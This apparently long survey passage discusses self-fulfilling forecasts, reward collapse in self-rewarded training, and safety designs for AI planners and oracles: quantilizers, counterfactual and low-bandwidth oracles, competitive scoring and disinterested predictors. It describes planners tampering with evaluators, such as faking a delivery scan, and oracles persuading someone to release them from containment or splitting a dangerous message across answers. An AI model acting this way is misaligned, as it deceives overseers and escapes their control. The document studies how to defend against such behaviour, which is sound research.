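The early success and the later collapse have partly different explanations. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewards based on a model's own answers or confidence strengthen the preferences it already has, which helps when its first preference is usually right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a majority reward, the answer that starts out most probable eventually reaches a probability of 1, even if it is wrong.

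Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a simple formula for a problem with two possible answers. Suppose the model gives the first answer with probability p, and training takes the majority of three attempts as correct. The average push towards the first answer is then proportional to:

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. A model that gives the right answer 60% of the time will drift towards always giving it, and one that starts at 40% will drift towards never giving it. As with the bank forecasts, the middle fixed point is unstable and the ones on either side are stable.

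The formula explains why a model becomes certain of its answer to each problem, but not why it ends up giving the same answer to every problem. Ding starts from a finding by He and colleagues that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but failed with 512 or more. The problems share parts of the network, so a slight general tendency, such as a preference for a certain number, can affect all the answers. Each problem's own preference gets only a small share of the training, which shrinks as the number of problems grows, while every problem strengthens the general tendency. With more problems, individual preferences take longer to settle, so the general tendency has more time to grow and override them.

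In Ding's simulations, the number of problems needed for a collapse was roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ measures how strongly the shared tendency affects each answer, so halving λ meant that a collapse took about four times as many problems. In a small language model, removing the shared tendency prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory was less exact for this model and predicted fewer collapses than occurred.

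Other experiments suggest that the problem is common. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested rewards for agreeing with the majority answer and rewards for confidence on several models. Prolonged training caused failures in all but one, which specialised in mathematics, and even that model collapsed when rewarded for confidence. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training became stable when the researchers removed the wrong majority answers. This confirms that those answers cause much of the damage, but removing them requires knowing the correct answers.

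Several newer methods ignore majority answers that look unreliable or intervene when a possibly correct answer is disappearing from the votes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) finds that these methods reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. He et al. had more lasting success with rewards based on checking answers, in tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it.

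## Planners that predict their own actions and success

A planner is supposed to make its own forecasts come true, so a filter that rejected every answer that affects the outcome it predicts would leave the planner with nothing useful to return.

But asking for any plan that will succeed, such as any plan that gets a parcel to Lisbon by Friday, can still go wrong in two ways. The plan may influence whatever judges success without achieving the goal, or the planner may treat its own choice of plan as evidence that circumstances are favourable.

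### Plans that work on the judge

Suppose an evaluator scores each plan by the chance that the courier's tracking page will show "delivered" by Friday. Most plans can achieve this only by getting the parcel to Lisbon, but the planner could also pay a depot worker to scan the parcel as delivered before it leaves. The evaluator correctly gives this plan a score of 0.99, because the page would almost certainly show "delivered" even if the parcel had not arrived.

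Suppose the planner draws plans at random from those an experienced shipping clerk might propose, and returns the highest-scoring one. In this invented example, 1 plan in 10,000 tampers with the page and scores 0.99, while the scores of the other plans are spread evenly between 0 and 0.95.

| Plans searched | Average score of the best honest plan | Chance of returning a tampering plan |
|---|---|---|
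| 10 | 0.864 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.941 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.949 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.950 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.950 | over 99.9% |

Searching 10,000 plans instead of 100 raises the best honest plan's score by less than one percentage point, but makes tampering about 63 times as likely. Honest plans can't score above 0.95 because couriers are sometimes late. Tampering avoids this limit, so a wide enough search almost always selects a plan that tampers.

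A plan can also influence the evaluator directly, for example through wording that a learned evaluator overrates. Then even the tracking page may never show "delivered". A wider search also finds more of these plans, much as it found more wrong reasoning steps that scored high by chance in the experiments by Dalal and colleagues.

A planner can cause harm without tampering. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a planner told to win money on the stock market. If its instructions cover only money, it has no reason to avoid a plan that happens to crash the market.

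### Quantilizers

The announcement introduced a paper by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, who proposed the quantilizers mentioned earlier. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over plans, such as the probability that the clerk would propose each one. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top share q of the distribution, and draws one plan at random from that share, in proportion to the clerk's probabilities.

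If q is 1%, no plan can become more than 100 times as likely as it was for the clerk. Tampering therefore has a probability of at most 1%, however high it scores. In general, for any kind of harm:

average harm from the quantilizer ≤ average harm from the trusted distribution ÷ q

If the clerk's plans cause an average of £2 of unforeseen damage, the quantilizer's plans cause an average of at most £200. The designer doesn't have to know what the damage might be, because the bound comes from the plans' probabilities, not their content.

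This lowers performance. With q at 10%, an honest plan from the quantilizer scores about 0.90 on average, and tampering has a probability of 0.1%. Lowering q to 1% raises the average score to about 0.945 but makes tampering ten times as likely. The quantilizer will also miss most brilliant ideas. If the clerk would think of a certain plan one time in a million, a quantilizer with q at 1% will choose it at most one time in 10,000.

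How much safety the bound provides also depends on how safe the clerk's plans are. If one in a million of those plans would cause a disaster, raising that to one in 10,000 may be unacceptable. Repetition adds to the risk. A quantilizer that plans 100 separate deliveries with q at 1% has a 63% chance of tampering at least once. Applying the method to each step of a plan is worse, because five steps with q at 10% could make a harmful sequence 100,000 times as likely as it was for the clerk.

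An exact quantilizer would have to score every possible plan, which is rarely practical. A simple substitute is to draw 100 plans and return the best, which also can't make any plan more than 100 times as likely. This is why the search of 100 plans in the table tampers only 1% of the time.

### Observing a choice and making one

The trusted distribution could come from a model trained on records of the clerk's work. If a designer skips the scoring and just asks the model what the clerk did when the parcel arrived on time, this can fail even without tampering, because the clerk may have known things the planner doesn't.

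*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model is trained on records of the expert's play. Given that the expert opened box 1, the model correctly predicts that the prize is there.

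Now the model plays by itself and has no information about where the prize is. It imitates the expert by picking each box with equal probability. Whichever box it picks, if it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize.

The model has confused observing a choice with making one. The expert's choice depends on where the prize is, so it carries information about the prize. The model's own choice doesn't. Statisticians write "do" for an action that someone sets from outside, which they call an intervention:

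- P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1
- P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

Conditioning on success leads to the same mistake. Suppose the sea is calm on 20% of days. The ferry always delivers on time in calm weather and never in a storm, while the train delivers on time on 60% of days, whatever the weather. The clerk checks the forecast, then uses the ferry on calm days and the train on stormy ones.

| | Ferry | Train |
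|---|---|---|
| On time in the clerk's records | 100% | 60% |
| On time if the planner chooses it without a forecast | 20% | 60% |

A planner that picks the option with the best record will always choose the ferry, predict certain success and fail four times in five. A planner that imitates a random successful delivery does better. Calm days account for 29% of the successes, so it uses the ferry 29% of the time and delivers on time in 48% of cases. A planner that imitated any of the clerk's deliveries, successful or not, would use the ferry only 20% of the time and deliver on time in 52% of cases. Imitating only the successes lowers the success rate because the planner takes the ferry more often, but calm days are no more common.

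The mistake can grow over a series of choices. Suppose one of two couriers, North or South, is on strike all week. The clerk knew which and chose the working one 90% of the time. Parcels are late 20% of the time with the working courier and 60% of the time with the striking one. A planner without the clerk's information picks North three times, and all three parcels are late. Each late parcel should divide the odds that North is working by three, so the planner should now put the probability that North is on strike at about 96%. But if it treats each of its own choices as if the clerk had made it, each choice also multiplies those odds by nine, and the planner puts the probability that North is working at about 96%.

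In this case, the planner's choice changes only its own beliefs and the strike goes on, whereas a self-fulfilling forecast comes true. Ortega and colleagues imagine a similar failure in which a fast-food chatbot keeps returning to its own claim that cheeseburgers are on the menu after the customer has corrected it.

The proposed remedy is for the planner to learn only from the effects of its actions. It can sample a guess about the circumstances from its current beliefs, do what the expert would do if the guess were right, and update only on the result. This method, Thompson sampling, approaches the expert's behaviour under broad conditions. But the planner needs to know which hidden facts guided the expert, and records of actions and results may not reveal them. If the planner can see everything relevant that the expert saw, such as the weather forecast, it makes the same predictions whether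 it observes an action or takes it, and the problem disappears.

A planner can sometimes be right to draw conclusions from its own choice. If opening box 1 caused the prize to be there, the model's certainty would be justified. The probabilities could look the same whether or not opening the box had this effect, so the planner also has to know what causes what.

### Choosing a belief that will come true

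We can learn a lot about what a planner will do from its choice, even if we learn nothing about the weather. *On decision-prediction fixed points* points out that an agent has in effect decided on its next action if it models its own thinking well enough to predict that action.

An agent's prediction of its own success can affect whether it succeeds. In "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013), the philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines Bob at the edge of a chasm, where his chance of leaping across equals his confidence that he can. If he is 30% confident, his chance is 30%, and if he is certain, he will succeed. Every degree of confidence is a fixed point, so evidence can't determine which he should have. But if he wants to reach the other side, certainty seems the obvious choice.

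Abram Demski has set out a theory, FixDT or "fixed-point decision theory", that makes this reasoning general. He credits the ideas to Scott Garrabrant and several others, including himself. The agent starts with a function b, which gives the probabilities it expects to hold if it adopts the probabilities p. This is the reaction function again, as the agent understands it. FixDT has two rules:

1. The agent may adopt p only if b(p) = p.
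2. Among the beliefs that pass, it adopts the one with the best expected result.

The agent needs no separate list of actions, because an action is something in the world that responds to the agent's beliefs. Suppose an engineer wires a robot's arm so that it rises with probability 3p² − 2p³, where p is the probability the robot assigns to the arm rising. The robot's belief is accurate at the fixed points, which are 0, 0.5 and 1. A robot that wants its arm up adopts the belief that the arm will rise, and it does.

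Demski doubts that an agent could learn which beliefs will work. In the fundraising drive, a forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9 would be accurate. Suppose an agent wrongly thinks that the true chance always lies halfway between its forecast and 0.1. It expects a forecast of 0.9 to produce a chance of 0.5, so it rules out 0.9 and settles on 0.1. At 0.1 its theory gives the correct chance, so the agent never finds out that 0.9 would also have worked. As in the five-and-ten problem, a false claim about the rejected option survives because the agent never tests it.

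An agent can still learn from experience about fixed points that attract nearby beliefs. If the robot is 90% sure that its arm will rise, the arm rises 97% of the time, which pushes the belief towards 1. Experience pushes beliefs near 0.5 away from that value, so the robot is unlikely to learn that 0.5 is a fixed point. One commenter on Demski's post saw little harm in using only the attracting points, though Demski had warned that attracting points can be terrible and the others can be wonderful.

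He gives the example of a news network that forecasts bank runs. Each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast. If it honestly raises its forecast each week to match, the number of runs doubles in about 14 weeks. Its executives could order reporters to cut every forecast by 10%, and runs would fall by about 5.5% a week. But the forecasts would no longer be honest, and viewers who noticed could correct for the cut.

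### The child on the grass

In FixDT, an agent uses its other goals to choose between accurate beliefs. Greaves asks whether a rational person whose only goal is accuracy should believe whatever would make their beliefs most accurate.

In her hardest case, Emily sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. Each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is Emily's confidence that the first child is there.

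If Emily trusts her eyes, x is 1 and each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. The best she can do is to be 50% confident about each, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per child and 2.5 in total. If she convinces herself that the grass is empty, all ten come out, and she can be certain that they will. She is then completely wrong about one child and completely right about ten, for a total error of 1. For confidence levels in between, her average total error is:

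1 + 3x − 1.5x²

This is lowest when x is 0. Greaves calls the offer an epistemic bribe. With four children in the summerhouse, Emily would gain nothing by accepting it, but with five or more she would.

Greaves compares several theories that treat belief as a choice aimed at accuracy. An evidential theory rates a belief by how accurate it is likely to be, given that Emily holds it, while a causal theory rates it by how accurate it would be if she adopted it. Her belief both predicts and causes what the children do, so the two kinds of theory give the same answer here, which is that she should take the bribe. Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, note that this is the only one of Greaves's five cases that is a problem for every such theory she discusses.

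In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein reply that these theories are wrong to rate the act of adopting a belief by its effects, because rationality concerns how well the belief fits the world as it is. The table compares the answers and adds another of Greaves's cases, in which Alice's insecure boss promotes her with probability 1 − x if her confidence in being promoted is x.

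| Theory | Bob's confidence in his leap | Alice's confidence in promotion | Emily and the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential or causal, valuing only accuracy | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | takes it |
| Konek and Levinstein | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | refuses it |
| FixDT | 1, if he wants to cross | 0.5 | refuses it |

FixDT makes Emily refuse because her only self-consistent belief is that the first child is there and each of the others has a 50% chance of coming out. The first two rows repeat the distinction between performative optimality and performative stability from forecast scoring. The bribe is optimal but not stable, because once all ten children are outside, Emily would be even more accurate if she admitted that the first child was there.

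Konek and Levinstein compare taking the bribe to buying your partner socks for her birthday and then giving her a pill that makes her want socks. The present would match her wishes perfectly, but only because you changed her wishes to fit it. They accept that a rational Emily knowingly gives up some accuracy. They also accept that some situations leave no rational belief at all, as when Alice's boss will certainly promote her if her confidence in being promoted is below one half and certainly won't otherwise. The coast road example has the same structure, with drivers in place of the boss. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew rejects their reply and argues that the intuition against taking the bribe is mistaken.

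Joyce and Weatherson argue that taking the bribe doesn't improve Emily's accuracy if we count everything she believes. Greaves scores eleven beliefs, one per child. But Emily also has beliefs about combinations, such as "the first child is on the grass if and only if the second comes out". If she takes the bribe, this is sure to be true, but she is certain it is false. She would be certain of a wrong arrangement of the children, out of 2,048 possible ones, and therefore completely wrong about exactly half of the propositions that describe them. Her average squared error would be 0.5, compared with just under 0.25 if she refuses.

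This answers Greaves's case, but Joyce and Weatherson say their proof doesn't cover milder bribes, such as one where Emily only has to lower her confidence in a truth from one half to one quarter. Their reply also gives little protection to someone training a predictor, because trainers usually score a short list of questions, as weather services do when they score each day's rain forecast separately. A predictor scored only on the eleven children would still do best by denying that the child in plain view is there.

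Some philosophers would let Emily take the bribe. Sharadin, in *Epistemic Consequentialism*, examines the complaint that such bargains ignore the separateness of propositions, much as some moral theories ignore the separateness of persons, and argues that the comparison doesn't support a ban on trade-offs. The *Counterfactualism Handout* also defends norms of this kind and relates them to the philosopher David Barnett's proposal that you may assert something if it would be likely enough to be true once you asserted it. By that standard, a forecaster may properly announce a run on a sound bank if enough depositors are listening to make the run likely.

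## Ways to remove the influence or the choice

A forecast that starts a bank run can be accurate, but few people would want a predictor that returns it. Researchers have proposed several designs to prevent such forecasts. Some stop the predictor from gaining by its influence, or limit what it can say. Others accept that answers influence people, but remove either the predictor's freedom to choose between accurate answers or its reason to prefer one outcome to another. Much of this work calls a predictor an oracle, meaning an AI system that only answers questions.

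### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle, which can earn a score only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose the newspaper from the earlier example uses one to forecast a bank run, and the chance of a run is 10% if no forecast appears. One round goes like this:

1. The newspaper asks for the chance of a run this month, and the predictor answers.
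2. Before anyone sees the answer, a random device decides whether to erase it. Say it does this in 1 round out of 100.
3. If the device spares the answer, the predictor gets a score of zero whatever happens. The newspaper switches it off and only then reads and publishes the answer.
4. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a sealed copy, waits until the end of the month and scores it against what happened.

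In an erased round, depositors have read no forecast and the bank faces its usual 10% risk of a run. Under the quadratic score, a forecast of 10% averages 0.82, while a forecast that a run is certain averages −0.8. Forecasting a certain run was the best report when the newspaper published and scored every forecast, but it is now the worst. Only months when depositors read no forecast count towards the score, so a forecast can't raise its score by frightening them.

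In general, the predictor scores best by reporting what it would expect if nobody read the answer. This holds however capable it is, as long as nothing can tamper with the automatic scoring and the predictor aims only to maximize its score for the current round.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 invented companies, with a small neural network as the predictor. When the network publishes a profit forecast, the company earns 70% of what it would have earned without it, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero in the erased rounds, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For example, a company that would have earned 6 gets a forecast of 6 and ends up earning 7.8. An accurate public forecast for that company would have been 10.5, but this design does not search for that number.

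The design also limits what people can ask. Somebody has to measure the outcome even in the erased rounds, so a hospital that asks whether a treatment works must sometimes try the treatment without having seen the answer. The predictor also learns slowly, because it learns only from erased rounds. If 1 round in 100 is erased, it takes about 10,000 questions to collect 100 scored answers.

### Oracles that learn from one another

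Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against having the newspaper ask a second oracle when the device erases the first one's answer. The first oracle could anticipate that people will read the second one's answer, and its own best answer would then describe a world in which a forecast influenced people.

The same thing can happen without anyone breaking the rules. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that building one oracle would be evidence that others could exist. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own answer, but it accounts for people seeing the other's.

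Suppose two newspapers forecast the bank run in this way, and depositors react the same way to either forecast. If the second newspaper announces 65%, the chance of a run is about 66% even when the first newspaper's forecast is erased, so the first does best by saying 66%. The second then adjusts to that, and the two forecasts climb towards 90%, as they did under repeated retraining, even though each newspaper is scored only on its own forecasts that nobody read. The newspapers could avoid this by sharing one random device that erases both forecasts in the same rounds, but every other influential forecaster would have to use the same device.

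Rubi and Johannes also consider asking the oracle what would happen if it didn't exist. People in that world would still want an answer, so they might build another oracle, and the problem would return. The oracle could instead describe a world where nobody can build oracles, but such a world may be too different from ours to be useful, and nobody knows how to train a predictor on it. A more practical option is to ask what would happen if a much simpler system, with fixed answers, took the oracle's place. That stays close to the real world, but the forecast depends on which simple system the designers choose.

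### Is it the wrong question?

Heitzig makes the more basic objection that anyone who reads a counterfactual oracle's answer is no longer in the world it describes. *Contest*, a post announcing a $1,000 prize for good questions to put to such systems, concedes that the answer might therefore not mean anything real to the people who read it.

If every driver takes the coast road when there is no forecast, a counterfactual oracle will predict with certainty that there will be a jam. Broadcasting that prediction will keep the road clear, so the prediction will be wrong.

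This objection is strong if the person asking wants to know what will happen next. It is much weaker if they want to filter out claims that depend on being announced. The world in which nobody reads the answer is then the right one to ask about, because such claims would probably be false there. In the erased rounds, "This bank will fail", said of a sound bank, does badly, while "the favourite will win" does well at 90%.

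The filter removes self-fulfilling claims but lets through self-defeating ones, such as the forecast of a traffic jam. Someone who wants to exclude both could keep only claims that are likely to be true whether or not people read them. The counterfactual oracle doesn't check whether a claim would be true if people read it, and adding that check again requires predicting how they will react.

### Choosing from a short list

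Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the answers to a list that its designers have checked in advance, which in the simplest version is just "yes" and "no". The designers don't have to understand the predictor's goals, because it can't output anything that isn't on the list. If the owner in Armstrong's company example had limited the oracle to "more than last year" and "less than last year", it could not have given a profit figure that spelled out SUPERINT.

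One dangerous answer is enough to make a list unsafe. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which the predictor gets its highest possible reward if an answer persuades someone to release it from containment. Suppose a list has 999 harmless answers and one that would do this. Picking at random would reduce the risk to 1 in 1,000, and a quantilizer would also limit the risk. But a predictor that maximizes reward will pick the dangerous answer every time, so adding more harmless answers doesn't help.

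The list therefore has to be short enough to check, and people may try to get around this limit by combining answers. If designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, they can allow 32 answers. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits, so they might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle that tries to maximize its total reward over many questions could do this alone, so each question has to be a separate episode.

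A short list also does not prevent ordinary self-fulfilling answers. Suppose the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the predictor's reward depends on how well the share it names performs over the next week. No company name is dangerous to read, but naming a company can attract buyers. The predictor may do best by naming a small company whose price is easy to push up. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely, because the oracle is then "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

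They recommend questions where the answer doesn't affect the outcome, or at least doesn't change which answer is best. They call the second kind "top answer preserving". For example, asking which share will perform best this week qualifies if the share named would have been the best anyway and naming it only increases its lead. But to know whether a question qualifies, the designers need some idea of what would have happened if the oracle had said nothing.

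A comparison can sometimes remove part of an answer's influence on the oracle's reward. If a funder asks an oracle which research project is most likely to succeed and then pays for that project, the money may produce the success. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random and rewarding the oracle for the difference between the two projects' success. Both projects then get money, so the oracle can't gain merely by directing funds to its choice. It might still gain if its recommendation attracted better staff.

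### Reporting a range instead of choosing a number

Heitzig's design removes the predictor's choice between self-consistent answers by making it report a set of probabilities that a rule determines in advance. The design doesn't try to remove the influence of answers, since people consult a predictor so that its answer can affect what they do.

The rule has to define when a set is self-consistent. Requiring only that announcing the set leads to a probability inside it would still leave the predictor with a choice. In the example of the founder whose investors read the forecast, the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both pass this test. They have no number in common, so there is no single smallest set that passes. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also passes, but the founder would learn nothing from it.

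Heitzig's stricter test allows for readers who narrow the answer down. A founder who is told "between 0.1 and 0.4" might act as if the answer were 0.2. Whatever part of the set she acts on, the resulting probability must also be in the set, and the set may contain only numbers that some such reading would produce. The smallest set that passes is called the least fixed point. The predictor can build it up as follows:

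1. Estimate the founder's chance of success if the predictor refuses to answer. This baseline is 0.4, so 0.4 goes into the set.
2. Estimate what would happen if she acted on 0.4. Her chance would fall to about 0.31, so 0.31 goes in too.
3. Do the same for every part of the larger set. Acting on 0.31 alone would give about 0.23, and acting on "0.31 or 0.4" would give about 0.27.
4. Continue until no part of the set leads to a number outside it, and include any values that the numbers approach but never reach.

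Adding a number to the set can add possible reactions but never remove one. By the Knaster-Tarski theorem, a smallest set therefore always exists, even if the founder's reactions are discontinuous. If the answer had no influence, the set would contain only the ordinary forecast.

In the founder's case, the result is every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus separate points up to 0.40. This is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers allowing only unbroken intervals, which here gives 0.10 to 0.40. Under certain conditions on how people react, such an interval always runs from the baseline to the forecast someone would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly correcting it.

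Although 0.8 and 0.9 are both self-consistent, neither version includes them, because corrections that start below the precarious 0.8 lead down to 0.1. A baseline of 0.79 would give an interval from 0.1 to 0.79, while a baseline of 0.81 would give one from 0.81 to 0.9. A tiny change in the estimate of what happens without an answer can therefore reverse the message.

That estimate may also be hard to make. If founders usually publish the predictor's answer, investors might treat a refusal as bad news, which would lower the baseline. Heitzig also acknowledges that the predictor sees only the outcome of the report it actually made and must estimate the effects of all the others.

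Heitzig's "even-handed" variant depends less on the baseline because it starts with both the baseline and every self-consistent number, then adds whatever else the test requires. For the founder, this gives the range from 0.1 to 0.9. The variant treats the three self-consistent answers alike, but the range is too wide to help her decide much.

Both variants still influence her. In Heitzig's example, vague answers unsettle the founder and pull her chance of success towards 0.4. The formula for her reactions gives these results:

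| What the predictor reports | Founder's chance of success |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.40 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 (smallest interval) | about 0.22 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 (even-handed) | about 0.41 |
| exactly 0.9 | 0.90 |

So the smallest interval nearly halves her chances compared with silence. The designer who picked the rule has influenced this outcome, perhaps without knowing, though the predictor hasn't chosen it. Heitzig leaves open which variant is better. The proposal guarantees that the predictor can't learn to use the choice for some purpose of its own, and other people can at least inspect a designer's rule.

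### Making predictors compete

A predictor can also lose its incentive to steer people if steering never improves its score. Hudson achieves this by scoring each predictor on how much better it does than its rivals.

In Hudson's example, a hospital's intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No single forecast is accurate, because a forecast above 70% triggers the care that lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or less leaves the risk at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which doesn't trigger the care, so 90% of these patients die.

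The hospital could instead ask for two conditional forecasts, one with extra care and one without. But a lone predictor can mislead it, as with the publisher's two novels. If the predictor falsely claims that extra care would make things worse, the hospital withholds the care and the predictor's quadratic score averages 0.82, compared with 0.68 if it reports honestly.

Suppose two predictors, A and B, both know the true risks. Each predictor's final score is its own quadratic score minus the other's. For each option, the hospital uses the more favourable of the two forecasts. Both predictors correctly forecast 90% for the option without care. The table shows what happens when their forecasts for the option with care differ or agree.

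| Forecast death rate with care | What the hospital does | A's final score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both say 20% | gives care | 0 |
| A says 95%, B says 20% | gives care | −1.125 |
| A and B both say 95% | withholds care | 0 |

Making the outcome more predictable raises both quadratic scores equally, so A gains nothing from it. The last row isn't stable either, because if B switches to the honest 20%, the hospital gives care and B is 1.125 ahead. Hudson proves that with two or more predictors, the decision-maker takes the best option in every equilibrium, and all the predictors are honest about that option. They may still be somewhat wrong about the other options.

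Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only competitive rules like these can do this, so honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without competition got better at predicting the chosen action but worse at predicting the others, and their user's results soon stopped improving. Competition kept the user's results improving and also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

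The theorems assume that all the predictors have the same information. Hudson wants to relax this assumption, and notes that it matters less if both forecasts come from one model, as in the simulation. But two copies of a model may share the same mistake, and their relative scores would then both be zero, so the scoring wouldn't correct it. The method also needs a single decision-maker, such as a hospital, choosing between known options. It doesn't fit a case where ten thousand depositors read a newspaper and each decide separately.

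### Training without a signal from consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor that has no stake in the effects of its answers. The paper sets out requirements for such a system and proves results about it, but doesn't present a working version.

The predictor learns from a fixed set of records to estimate the probability that a careful reasoner would assign to a claim after seeing them. The records separate facts from things people said, so "the bank is insolvent" and "a columnist wrote that the bank is insolvent" are different statements. This way, the predictor learns to explain what people say and not just to imitate it. Nothing in training may reward the predictor for the effects of its published answers. This requires more than stopping the gradient, because engineers also may not keep whichever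 version of the model turned out to be most accurate after release.

The predictor still has to model the effects of its answers. It learns to treat an announcement as an action from outside, much as a planner should treat its own choices, so it can answer questions such as "how likely is a run if the newspaper announces 90%?" These answers describe the reaction function, which is how the probability of the event depends on what is announced. A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish.

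For the bank, the scaffold would find that 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. Bengio and colleagues require it to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. By that criterion, it would publish 0.1. If no answer is self-consistent, as on the coast road, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. But the closest forecast for that road is still wrong by about 50 percentage points, so it may be better to publish nothing.

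The scaffold also includes a guardrail that compares publishing an answer with withholding it. If the bank has a 10% risk of a run when the newspaper publishes no forecast, a forecast of 90% would multiply the odds of a run by 81, and the guardrail would block it. A forecast of 10% would leave the odds unchanged.

Heitzig suggests that the scaffold use the least fixed point, a criterion that doesn't depend on which outcome is better. For this bank, it gives the same answer as the cautious rule, because a baseline of 0.1 gives a set containing only 0.1. If the baseline were 0.65, Heitzig's interval would run from 0.65 to 0.9, while the cautious rule would still publish 0.1 and perhaps save the bank. The cautious rule seems preferable here, but it makes the scaffold an agent with a goal. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but argue that people can read and change a goal in the scaffold's code,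 whereas a goal inside the predictor could go unnoticed.

Their argument for safety has four main ingredients:

- Training contains no signal that depends on the consequences of the predictor's answers.
- Among untrained predictors with any given level of error, only a tiny fraction are dangerous.
- Training doesn't greatly increase that fraction by accident.
- Nobody has chosen the starting assumptions or the data to steer the outcome.

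If at most 1 in a billion predictors at each level of error is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in a million. These numbers are invented, and Bengio and colleagues say the real ones can't be computed in practice. The theorem is just multiplication, so the argument depends on whether the real fraction and multiplier are both small.

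Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a capable predictor might develop hidden goals even if training never rewards them. They reply that causing a serious harm would take many errors that fit together. In their example, a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent chance of 1 in 100, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. But errors from a single hidden goal wouldn't be independent. Their theorem doesn't assume independence, and they argue that such a goal would have to show up either in the predictor's written explanations or as a rare pattern of errors. They concede that a predictor might have beliefs it can't put into words, so this part of the problem remains open.

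The argument also does not cover harms that one mistaken answer could cause. That is a serious gap for self-fulfilling forecasts, because a single announcement can start a bank run. Protection then has to come from the guardrail and the rule for choosing between fixed points, and both depend on the predictor being right about how people would react. Even if it is right, many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add too much. Bengio and colleagues leave that problem to future designs, and they also leave open what happens when several such predictors interact.

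The ban on learning from consequences applies only within each training run, so the data for the next run may include records of what happened after forecasts were published. If the forecasts caused some of those events, the new predictor could inherit the drift that repeated retraining produces, unless it correctly identifies the forecasts as causes.

### From "how likely is this?" to "find anything that passes"

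These designs mostly answer questions about a given event or a given set of actions. The closest result for an open-ended query is Armstrong and O'Rourke's version of the counterfactual oracle, which names the most likely value of a quantity and states its probability. Under one such scoring rule, which applies only to rounds where the answer is erased, a predictor that announces probability p scores 2p − p² if its claim comes true and −p² if it doesn't. If the predictor reports the claim's true probability, its expected score is that probability squared, so it does best by naming the most likely claim.

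Suppose this predictor must name a surprising event. In the erased rounds, the bank run has a 10% chance of happening, and naming it earns an average score of 0.01. Private seismograph readings make an eruption 95% likely, and naming that earns an average of 0.90, so the predictor names the eruption.

Beyond this case, the conclusions are inferred from how the designs work and have not been proved. The counterfactual oracle seems to carry over best to open-ended search, because it changes the test a claim has to pass. In the earlier model with 10,000 candidate claims, scoring only erased answers would cut the share of passing answers that are influenceable from 75% to 0.5%, the same as for sealed answers. However, the automatic system would have to judge any claim the predictor might name, which is much harder than recording a share price. The predictor would also have many passing claims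 to choose from, and people would read most of its choices. Rubi and Johannes warn that even a counterfactual oracle could distort its answers to get easier questions later, if it were optimized for more than its current score.

The benefit of a short list extends to open-ended search only if the list's designers can recognise influenceable claims. Suppose they remove 49 of the 50 influenceable claims from the pool and miss one. If the predictor picks at random among the claims that pass, it returns the missed claim about 6% of the time. If it picks the claim most likely to come true once announced, and has no special evidence about the others, it returns the missed claim every time.

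Heitzig's construction suggests answering with a list of claims instead of a single one. The searcher would start with the claims that would come true if it said nothing, then add any claim that would come true if people read part of the list so far, and continue until nothing new appeared. The list would exclude a run on a sound bank unless reading another claim on the list would cause one. It would still include a traffic jam that a forecast would prevent. The reader would make the final choice and might publish one claim and ignore the rest.

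Competition between predictors and training without consequences apply less directly to open-ended search, because they make the predictor honest without changing the criterion for choosing a claim. Two honest predictors asked which claim would come true if announced may both correctly name the bank run. Hudson's method can search 10,000 options with about 14 comparisons, but it finds whatever the user prefers, and a user who wants only a surprising claim that comes true may prefer the bank run.

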